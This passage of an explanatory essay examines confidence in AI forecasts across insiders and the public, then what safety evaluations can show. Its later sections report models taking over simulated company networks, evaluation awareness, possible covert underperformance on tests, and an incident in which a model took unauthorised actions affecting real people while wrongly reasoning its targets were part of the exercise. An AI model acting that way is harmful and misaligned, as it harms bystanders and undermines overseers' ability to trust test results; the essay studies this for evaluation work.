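Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), relied more on human judgement. They gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished work, which the models could not have seen in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Those authors knew the questions best, though they may have favoured their own approach. The study shows that the agents could do the engineering without producing acceptable research,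 but two questions are too few to show how often that would happen.

Neither study is likely to end the dispute. A believer can point out that newer models have come out since, and a sceptic can ask for a discovery that other researchers adopt. More judges would help, especially if they did not know which work came from a model, as in METR's study of software repairs.

### Doubts and claims that failed

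People on both sides have made confident statements that events or colleagues soon overturned.

| Date | Confident statement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years | It took several decades longer |
| 1997 | The astrophysicist Piet Hut said a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at Go | AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 |
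| 2016 | The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said AI would outdo radiologists within five years | Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly |
| May 2025 | A journal study reported that ChatGPT greatly improved learning | The publisher retracted it |
| June 2025 | Gary Marcus called Apple's paper on the puzzles "pretty devastating" | Language models went on to prove major theorems |
| October 2025 | Kevin Weil said GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems | Weil deleted the post |
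| October 2026 | OpenAI posted three manuscripts that shared a sign error | OpenAI withdrew them the next day |

Some of these cases are open to argument. Marcus has long wanted AI to combine language models with symbolic tools, and could reply that Lean is one. What Simon and Newell predicted did happen, but later than they predicted.

A correct report that an AI has not done something can also be mistaken later for a failed prediction that it could not. In August 2026, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had made progress on a related problem but had not proved the Riemann hypothesis. Three months later, Howlett reported Alpöge's proof. The August article was correct, and would have misled only readers who took it to mean that Claude could not prove the hypothesis.

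Counting the rows is not a fair way to find out whether believers or sceptics are usually right. People remember bold statements that failed better than cautious ones that held up. Failed claims are also easier to find than failed doubts, because journals publish retractions but nobody has to retract a doubt. But AI has done unusually well in mathematics, so examples from it make sceptics look worse than examples from open-ended research would. Unresolved claims do not appear at all. A fair count would need a list of claims and doubts collected before the outcomes were known, with a date for checking each one.

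## Does the certainty trough fit AI? Evidence on who is confident

Famous predictions come mostly from bold people, so they are weak evidence of how confident everyone else is. Recent surveys, interviews and trials cover engineers, customers, forecasters and the public. These studies were not designed to test the certainty trough, so placing their respondents on MacKenzie's curve is an inference.

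"Confidence in AI" also covers several beliefs that people can hold separately. A programmer may trust a model to write code today, doubt that AI will make scientific discoveries by 2030, expect it to do society more harm than good, and ignore published benchmark scores.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

One of the largest direct comparisons of insiders and outsiders comes from Anthropic. In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults, and Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its employees. For each of eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery, respondents said when they thought AI could match a skilled professional, whether or not any company would use it.

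The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about the next four years, according to *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). The table also includes two averages from *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the same research.

| Belief | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
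| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | More than half |
| Average share of my working hours that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| A task that suits AI now takes me a quarter of the usual time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| US economic growth in 2030 that the median person's answers imply | 5.4% | 17.1% |

Anthropic's staff were far less cautious than the public about the future, the opposite of what we would expect if the people who build a technology are the ones who doubt it.

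The percentages in the first two rows show how many people agreed with a statement, not how sure they were. If every employee thought a Nobel-level discovery was 60% likely, all of them could say yes. MacKenzie's curve is about uncertainty, and the best sign of that in this poll is the answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% of the public chose it, depending on the question, and the researchers left them out of the results. Counting them as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Anthropic's staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question.

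The 1,334 employees also came from every department. A researcher who tests models belongs on the left of the curve, but a lawyer or salesperson at the same company hears about the tests from colleagues, much as a customer does. If the researchers were more doubtful than other employees, a company-wide average would not show it.

### Forecasters from outside the laboratories

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a wider group of specialists, including scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute questioned them in April and May, along with members of the public and "superforecasters". Most of the superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

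The institute defined AGI as a system that does better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. Without the assumption that AGI arrives this century, the experts' even-odds date is later. If it does arrive, they give a 50% chance that it comes before 2050 and a 75% chance that it comes before 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance of arrival lowers these to 40% and 60%, so the even-odds date falls in the late 2050s.

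These experts sound much more cautious than Anthropic's staff, but the two surveys asked about different milestones. A system could make one Nobel-level discovery long before it could beat top professionals at every office job, so the surveys cannot show how far the groups differ.

Another question is easier to interpret because all three groups answered it. The institute asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours, by METR's measure. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups gave nearly the same forecast for the task length models would reach at that success rate by the end of 2026, between 3 and 3.5 hours. Taken at face value, the public's two answers imply that task length will double every seven or eight years and the experts' answers imply about every three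 years, whereas METR had measured doubling times of months.

In both surveys, people with very different knowledge agreed about the present or the near future but disagreed about what comes later. All three groups were probably too cautious about 2026, because METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, with more than seven months of the year left.

The certainty trough has no obvious place for outsiders with no stake in a technology, so superforecasters are hard to fit on it. They are outsiders to AI who expected faster progress than the experts, although nothing suggests that they were committed to the technology.

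Superforecasters also changed their minds more than the other groups. The institute's ten-point scale of historical importance puts credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's importance by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89. Experts went from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public from 7.18 to 7.25. Some well-known believers in rapid progress have also revised their forecasts. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) records that three researchers at the AI Futures Project moved their expected dates for AGI later during 2025, and that two of them moved theirs sooner in 2026. Those two reversals suggest that the researchers are less certain than their reputation implies.

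Small differences in wording can change what such surveys measure. The first summary of the panel's results, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. A reader objected that the question had instead asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone who is 80% sure that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

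### What engineers think of the models they have

Insiders sound less certain when they describe their own current work. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them, publishing the results that December as *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. Respondents used Claude in about 60% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work to it. They preferred to hand over tasks whose results they could easily check, and kept supervising the rest.

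This fits the left side of the curve well. These engineers had seen the model fail on code they understood, and they knew which tasks to keep for themselves. They were also enthusiastic about the tool, so doubt about what a model can do alone does not imply a low opinion of it.

A smaller survey of Anthropic employees in early 2026 also found doubt, which the company had a reason to welcome. Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could take over the work of an entry-level researcher. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the company relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees, because the model had done too well on most of the automated tests for them to be informative. Anthropic concluded that the model could not easily do the job. METR noted that one of the 16 had never directly put the model's chance of becoming such a replacement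 within three months below 50%.

Sixteen people is a small sample, and a low estimate of the model's abilities supported the company's conclusion that the risk was low. Insiders can therefore have an interest in making modest claims as well as boastful ones, depending on the question.

### Programmers who felt faster

The best evidence about overconfident users comes from METR's randomized trial in early 2025. Joel Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers, who brought 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24% before they started, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

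Becker and colleagues also asked for predictions from people who were not doing the work. Economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%, both further from the measured result than the developers' own prediction. This fits Collins's idea that distance lends enchantment, though the machine-learning specialists complicate it because they knew more than the developers about how models work but less about repairing these programs.

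The amended version of the curve predicts that customers become more doubtful once they test a model on their own work, but the developers' mistake shows that using a tool does not raise the same doubts as measuring it. They used AI on their own work for months and kept their mistaken belief because they had no way to compare each task with the same task done without AI.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for developers returning from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both error ranges included no change. When METR published these figures in February 2026, it warned that the true savings were probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI and some left out the tasks they expected it to help with most.

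The belief "AI makes me faster" was therefore wrong for a small group in early 2025 and may well have been right within a year. People who cite the 19% slowdown as a fact about today's AI leave out the date, the sample and the type of project. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed is not outdated. The 59% of Anthropic's staff who say that AI cuts some tasks to a quarter of the time or less are also judging their own speed. Company records offer some support for their belief. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. But more code or more contracts need not mean equally large time savings, and the researchers could not randomize who adopted the tools.

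### Answers that sound right

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, showed volunteers a model's answers to test questions, with its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The volunteers overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident but were no more accurate.

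The researchers could also use the model's internal data to estimate the probability it assigned to each answer. When they rewrote the explanations so that the wording matched those probabilities, people's estimates became more accurate. The volunteers resemble MacKenzie's missile planner because information about the uncertainty existed but did not reach the person using the answer. This comes closest, of the evidence on AI, to showing why the bottom of the trough exists.

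In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel combined data from many countries with six further studies and found that people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it. These people did not rate AI as more capable, but they were more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe, especially when it did something that seems to require human qualities, such as writing a poem. The study therefore supports the trough's contrast between doubtful producers and confident users less than its title suggests, because willingness to use AI is not the same as certainty about what it can do.

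### Buyers who distrust the scores

Unlike MacKenzie's committed users, many people who choose AI systems for a living do not take official figures on trust. For *More than Marketing*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 about how they use benchmarks. Eight worked on products (including engineers, a nurse and a venture capitalist), eight did research, and three worked on policy.

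All three groups used benchmarks to compare models. The researchers generally accepted public benchmarks as a measure of progress in their field. The product and policy people often found them inadequate for real decisions, even when their own organisation had built the benchmark. A low score could rule a model out, but a high score did not guarantee that anyone would adopt it. Several interviewees ran their own evaluations before deciding.

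The researchers who help to produce the scores trusted them more than the users did. This is the opposite of what the original curve predicts, and it fits the amended curve better. Differences in purpose explain much of the gap, since researchers comparing methods mostly need a ranking, while a nurse needs to know how a system performs on the ward.

Nineteen interviews cannot show how common this attitude is. Hardy and colleagues recruited interviewees through their professional networks, recommendations from earlier ones, and posts on LinkedIn and X. People with strong opinions about benchmarks are more likely to answer such a post, and a manager who simply buys the model at the top of the table probably would not.

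Specialists can also accept a test result but disagree about what would follow from it. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to imagine several results from tests of AI's ability to do AI research, and to predict the effects on the pace of progress and on society. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) explains that some people expect such abilities to transform the economy, while others doubt the effects would be that large.

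### What the doubters doubt

Surveys find that the public, the group most people think of as AI sceptics, objects to AI more than it doubts AI's abilities. In late 2025 Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans through the polling company YouGov for its *Public Record*. Three quarters rated AI at least as good as people at research, and 44% said the same of service and support, according to oracore.dev's *Anthropic's survey turns AI anxiety into policy*. Even where respondents thought AI was strong, nearly half wanted none of it in their own work.

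Someone who says "it can do my job and I don't want it to" would count as an opponent on MacKenzie's graph, but has no doubt about the technology.

The objections are partly social. In an Elon University poll in May 2026, 69% said that AI will weaken the bonds between people, and 64% agreed that it will undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. Yet 65% had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025 (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). The 64% who expect AI to replace people in most tasks have to believe that it can do those tasks.

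Other objections are economic. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October survey of more than 7,300 US adults, who expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs. Their overall view of AI was slightly negative, at 42 on a scale from 0 to 100. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reported similar expectations from a poll of nearly 11,000 people. That is probably the August poll of 10,980, so it should not count as separate evidence.

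Experts and the public differ most clearly over benefits. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 people who work on AI or study it. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. In an interview with Wiblin, Eileen Yam of Pew called the gap "night and day" and said the public uses AI for daily chores but fears that it will erode human abilities and escape control. The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel found a smaller gap on a similar question, 57.5% to 42%, possibly because its samples and answer options were different. In that panel, however, about two thirds of both experts and the public expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships.

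For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer questioned Claude users in 159 countries. Many expressed both hope and alarm in the same conversation, so they do not divide neatly into hopeful and fearful camps. One lawyer in Israel saved time by having AI review contracts but feared losing the ability to read them unaided.

Technical doubt is easier to find among academics. In early 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 researchers, most of them at universities, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Many respondents build AI systems, so they are producers by training. Some also work on other approaches, so they have the same kind of interest as the backers of radio guidance for missiles. Yann LeCun, for example, has long argued that language models are a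 dead end, and he left Meta to found a company that develops a different kind of system. The survey predates the proofs of 2026, and respondents might answer differently now. They could also doubt that current methods will lead to AGI while accepting everything those methods have achieved so far.

Some academic critics mainly question how fast AI will spread. Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts views about AI and work into three camps. "The patient", including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect the effects to take several decades. "The excited", including the investor Marc Andreessen, expect AI to bring workers more new opportunities than losses. "The alarmed", including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, expect AI to replace much of white-collar work within about ten years. In *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, Hamel and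 Zanini (2026) likewise criticize forecasts, such as the prediction that half of all jobs will be lost within a decade.

Amodei's alarm makes him hard to place on any graph that runs from trust to distrust. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that most people find AI only modestly useful, while many of the people who build it fear that it could severely damage or destroy humanity. Those builders are afraid because they are more certain of AI's power than the public is.

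### Where the trough fits

The answer depends on the belief.

| Belief | Who is more confident | Does the trough fit? |
|---|---|---|
| This answer is correct, or this tool saved me time | Users without an independent check | Yes |
| The published score predicts how the model will do for us | Academic researchers, more than buyers | Only with the amendment for buyers who run their own tests |
| AI can do these tasks today | Laboratory staff and the public about equally | No |
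| AI will do far more by 2030 | Laboratory staff | No, the order of producers and outsiders differs from the curve |
| AI will benefit society | Experts and superforecasters, more than the public | Poorly, because many doubters accept that AI is capable |

The certainty trough applies to claims that someone could check but most users don't. A developer could time every task, and a reader could look up every answer. Few do, and the rest stay confident.

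The certainty trough does not fit forecasts of AI, where confidence is highest among the people closest to the work and lower among the public. That resembles the simple picture MacKenzie rejected. Missile engineers had little reason to expect their next gyroscope to be many times better than the last, whereas people at AI laboratories have watched one model after another overtake its predecessor. MacKenzie also asked how well an existing missile works, but forecasts of AI are about systems that nobody has built yet, which therefore have no producers in his sense.

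The contradiction also doesn't show that the insiders are wrong. Since Anthropic polled its staff, AI systems have proved the Riemann hypothesis and other famous conjectures. A strict judge could say the question is still open because mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but 91% looks less like wishful thinking in December than it did in August. The share of the public expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had also risen, from 39% to 44%, when Morning Consult repeated its poll in late September.

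### Promotion, self-selection or access?

People who work at an AI company gain if others believe in its future. Anthropic filed to go public in October, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a workforce that includes true believers, people hoping to profit from the share sale and members of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI. The staff did not rate today's AI more highly than the public did, which is evidence against simple advertising, since today's AI is what the company sells. But a share price depends mostly on future profits, so an employee with shares has more reason to be optimistic about 2030 than about this year. The answers came from an internal poll, which makes deliberate salesmanship less likely but cannot rule out wishful thinking.

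Self-selection may explain more. People who expect AI to change the world apply to AI laboratories, and those who think it is overrated usually work elsewhere. The company may then strengthen the beliefs they arrive with. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post account of how Amodei leads the staff with essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks jokingly known as "Dario Vision Quests". According to the Post, these have established "a constellation of beliefs" at the company. If so, the answers in a poll of 1,334 employees are far from independent of one another.

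Sacher and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the two groups have different experience of AI. They point out that employees and the public reason alike about its consequences. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment. The groups differ in how much of their work they expect it to do. Anthropic's staff see more of AI than most people do. According to Wilmers and colleagues, by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote.

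The poll gives little support to the idea that the staff differ from the public because they have seen unreleased models. Someone who had used a far stronger model in private should say that AI can already do more, but the staff's view of current AI was close to the public's. They may have been thinking only of models on sale. Or they may differ because they have long experience of fast improvement, which outsiders could get by using each new release as intensively as the staff do.

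Heavy users outside the company are therefore a useful comparison, since they have neither salaries from Anthropic nor access to its private models. IT之家's *Anthropic调研：约半数Claude用户称AI已可承担一半以上的工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a survey of about 9,700 Claude users in which the most intensive users were the most optimistic. This does not prove that use creates optimism, because people who like a tool also use it more. According to the report's headline, about half of the users think AI can do at least half of their work. The figures in the report show only that about half put the share at 30% or more (33% said 30 to 60%, 14% said 60 to 90%, and about 4% said all of it).

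On this evidence, intensive use and self-selection probably explain more of the gap than promotion or secret models do. This is tentative because every survey so far questioned people only after they had joined the company or become heavy users.

### A survey that would decide

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow people over time. They could survey new employees on their first day at a laboratory and again a year later, along with applicants who turned down an offer. If newcomers are already as confident as their colleagues, self-selection is the main cause. If their confidence rises only after they begin to use unreleased models, and doesn't change among colleagues in the same building who lack that access, access is the better explanation. To measure how much of the stated confidence is promotion, the researchers could promise anonymity to a random half of the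 staff and tell the other half that investors will see their names and answers.

To test the trough itself, researchers would need to sort people more carefully, into those who evaluate a model, colleagues who rely on those evaluations, customers who measure their own results, customers who do not, critics with a technical argument, and critics whose objection is moral or economic. Everyone would answer the same questions about one named model, giving a probability with a range around it, and "don't know" would count as a result. For example, researchers could ask how likely the model is to complete a described task to a professional's standard, then have it attempt the task and have judges who do not know who predicted what grade the attempt.

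There may be too few evaluators to survey. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% on a yes-or-no question, a survey needs nearly 400 people in each group, and a given model may have fewer than 400 evaluators worldwide. Asking each respondent for probabilities on dozens of tasks would help, and would also let researchers compare the predictions with what happened. If evaluators give the tasks a 70% chance of success, customers who haven't tested the model give them 95%, and critics give them 30%, the trough exists regardless of how the model performs. The evaluators are right if the model completes 70% of the tasks, and the customers are right if it completes 95%.

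## What a safety evaluation can and cannot show

Companies and governments use safety evaluations to decide whether to release a model and how tightly to restrict it. Evaluators learn more from a model's success on such a test than from its failure. A model that breaks into a simulated network can do so under the conditions of the test, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have received too little help from the evaluators.

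Evaluators may also have tried too few times. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over one of AISI's simulated company networks in three of ten attempts, the same rate as the first version of Claude Mythos Preview. A model that succeeds 30% of the time will fail three attempts in a row about a third of the time. An evaluator who made only three attempts might easily have reported that GPT-5.5 couldn't take over the network.

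### How much a clean result should reassure

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. A test for that ability never raises a false alarm, but it misses 30% of the models that have the ability. Out of 100 such models, 20 have the ability and the test misses six of them. The other 80 also get a clean result. So six of the 86 models with a clean result, or about 7%, have the ability.

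Bayes' rule gives the answer for any starting figures. If p is the chance that the ability is present before the test and m is the miss rate, the chance that remains after a clean result is:

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

With a miss rate of 60%, this is 0.12 / 0.92, or about 13%.

| Miss rate | Remaining chance, starting from 20% | Remaining chance, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 7% | 23% |
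| 60% | 13% | 38% |
| 100% | 20% | 50% |

Anyone who treats a clean result as proof that the ability is absent is assuming, usually without noticing, that the miss rate is zero. A sceptic who answers every clean result with "the model may be hiding it" is assuming a miss rate of 100%, and no test could reassure them. Yet even the weaker test in this example cuts the risk by about a third.

Assuming the test gives no false alarms hardly affects the interpretation of negative results, but it matters a lot for positive ones. If the test wrongly finds the ability in 5% of the models that lack it, for instance because they found the answer online, a positive result raises the probability that a model has the ability from 20% to 78% instead of 100%. Evaluators can often rule out such errors by reading the transcript of a success. When a model fails, the transcript may show what went wrong, but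 not whether the model would have succeeded with better help.

The miss rate is hard to estimate because evaluators would need models known to have the ability and a count of how often the test missed it. They could train an ability into a model on purpose, but that ability might be easier to find than one that arose by accident. Looking back at old tests gives only a minimum for the rate, since nobody can count abilities that are still undiscovered. The rate also changes as people build better tools for the same model, such as the adapter that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

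### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a strong positive result. Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy has no weak route deliberately built in for models to find.

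GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated fault cut the twelfth short. The "five hours" in Constantin's headline was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. That model's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are unlikely to be luck. If the runs were independent, the model's true success rate under these conditions is very probably above 78%. Twelve failures would be much weaker evidence that the model can't do the task. A model with a 5% success rate would fail all twelve runs more than half the time, yet someone who could pay for 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

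The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The experiment therefore established what the two Astra models can do on this network, but not what Sol can do.

Three conditions limit what we can conclude from Astra's success. First, AISI tested the models without the safeguards OpenAI uses to stop them from helping with cyberattacks. This is the right way to find out what a model can do, since a refusal would hide the ability, but it is the wrong way to predict what a member of the public could get from the product. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help, compared with 59% for Sol. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told the Guardian it had tightened the safeguards before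 launching GPT-6.2 Astra.

The network also had automatic security controls but no security team watching it. AISI's result therefore does not show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once somebody responded. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks but 52% on evasion, barely above Sol's 51%. If these scores reflect how the models would perform against human defenders, Astra's advantage over Sol may be smaller on a well-watched network than on Zero Energy.

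Finally, a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started as an attacker with a foothold would. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can get from a foothold to control of the network, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

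The models also had no internet access, which made the task harder than a real attack. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This could have made the task harder or easier, because there were fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes a test may be able to do more than the test requires.

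Given GPT-6 Astra's success, Irregular may have missed an ability when it found that the model's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". But the conditions differed. Irregular's targets may have been harder, and its tests did not include AISI's setup error. The two findings can both be correct, but they would contradict each other if shortened to claims about whether Astra can hack hardened networks.

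### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It creates a problem that missile and engine testers don't have, because missiles and jet engines don't behave differently when they are being tested. US regulators revealed in 2015 that Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them, but engineers had written software to make them do so. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, for example because its training data describe many of them.

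Claude Mythos 5.2 is a current example. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos as the same underlying model as Fable, but with looser safeguards for approved organisations. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to look for signs that Mythos treated simulated conversations as tests. A judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that this recognition had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

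AISI found a much higher figure for a pre-release version. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The two percentages measure different things. A model can raise the possibility of a test without changing its behavior, and AISI's scenarios may also have looked more like tests than Anthropic's did.

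Neither figure measures how much the model's behaviour changes. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's system card gives neither the size nor the direction of the effect. Under Anthropic's written principles, Claude may point out a suspected test but should behave as if the consequences may be real. If Claude always behaved this way, evaluation awareness would do no harm.

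The missing information affects how much a clean result lowers the estimated risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a test misses a dangerous tendency 80% of the time if the model identifies the situation as a possible test, and 30% of the time otherwise. If the model does so in 43% of cases, the overall miss rate is 0.57 × 0.3 + 0.43 × 0.8, or about 52%, and a clean result lowers a 20% risk only to 11%. If it does so in 96% of cases, the miss rate is 78% and the remaining risk is 16%. But if identifying a possible test has no effect on whether the tendency appears, the miss rate stays at 30% and the remaining risk at 7%, however often the model does so.

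Evaluators could compare how a model behaves when it suspects it is being tested with how it behaves when it doesn't, but the situations differ in other ways too. For example, a scenario with a strong incentive to misbehave also tends to look artificial. Tests of dangerous abilities are also hard to interpret, because a model that covertly underperforms can look as if it lacks the ability.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluation awareness can make tests understate risk for the systems that most need scrutiny. This is true if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, but a model can also behave worse, as an accident at AISI showed in July 2026.

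AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access left on, as was its practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, an evaluator who made only three runs would have seen no such actions about half the time.

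Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

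Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought nobody could get hurt. The incident supports this advice, because the model was wrong about who was real. A model that is careless in what it takes to be a simulation will be dangerous when it mistakes a real situation for one.

Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behaved better when the two organisations repeated the scenario. They disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). More tests of the same kind won't settle this if the models recognise those too. Evidence from real use would help, because better training should also improve behaviour there.

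### How developers allow for what tests miss

Developers know their tests can miss things, and one of their replies is that they don't rely on any single test. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) considered evidence that Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own, with ten working days of access to the model and its visible reasoning.

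Combining evidence helps most when the pieces fail for different reasons. In the earlier example, one test with a 30% miss rate lowered a 20% risk to 7%. A second, independent test with the same miss rate would lower it to about 2%. If the second test misses whatever the first one misses, the risk stays at 7%. A hundred benchmarks may therefore add little if the model treats all of them as tests, or if one poor setup lowered every score. Interpretability tools can help here because they don't depend on the model's behavior, though they can also miss things.

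When a test has become too easy, other evidence can support a conclusion. METR's software tasks could not put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities, but METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model had chosen poor measures of success on one open-ended task, and its results fitted the existing trend. This judgement is sensible, but it is less certain than a result from a test the model could have passed but failed.

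Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines evidence more formally, dividing the argument that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe into eight main claims, several graded with terms such as "unlikely" or "somewhat likely". To argue that models have no severe hidden tendency to misbehave, Anthropic draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the models in question, and behavioural tests. This structure lets critics attack a particular step, but some steps may share a weakness. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. If it is, more than one of the claims could be weaker than it looks.

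A second reply is to leave a safety margin. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the company's highest level of cyber capability. A model can reach this level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. OpenAI began preparing stronger protections without waiting for proof. AISI's later results on Zero Energy supported the rating, so in this case the caution was justified.

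A margin is useful because the developer doesn't need to know the miss rate exactly. If safeguards would prevent the harm completely and the remaining risk is 7%, they are worth their cost when the harm would be more than about 14 times that cost. At 13%, the harm would have to be more than about eight times the cost. A serious cyberattack could easily meet either condition.

Safeguards can also hinder some people doing legitimate work. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1 use classifiers, programs that detect and block risky requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that the company chose a wider safety margin because the model's cyber capabilities had grown, and that the classifiers will therefore keep blocking some harmless requests.

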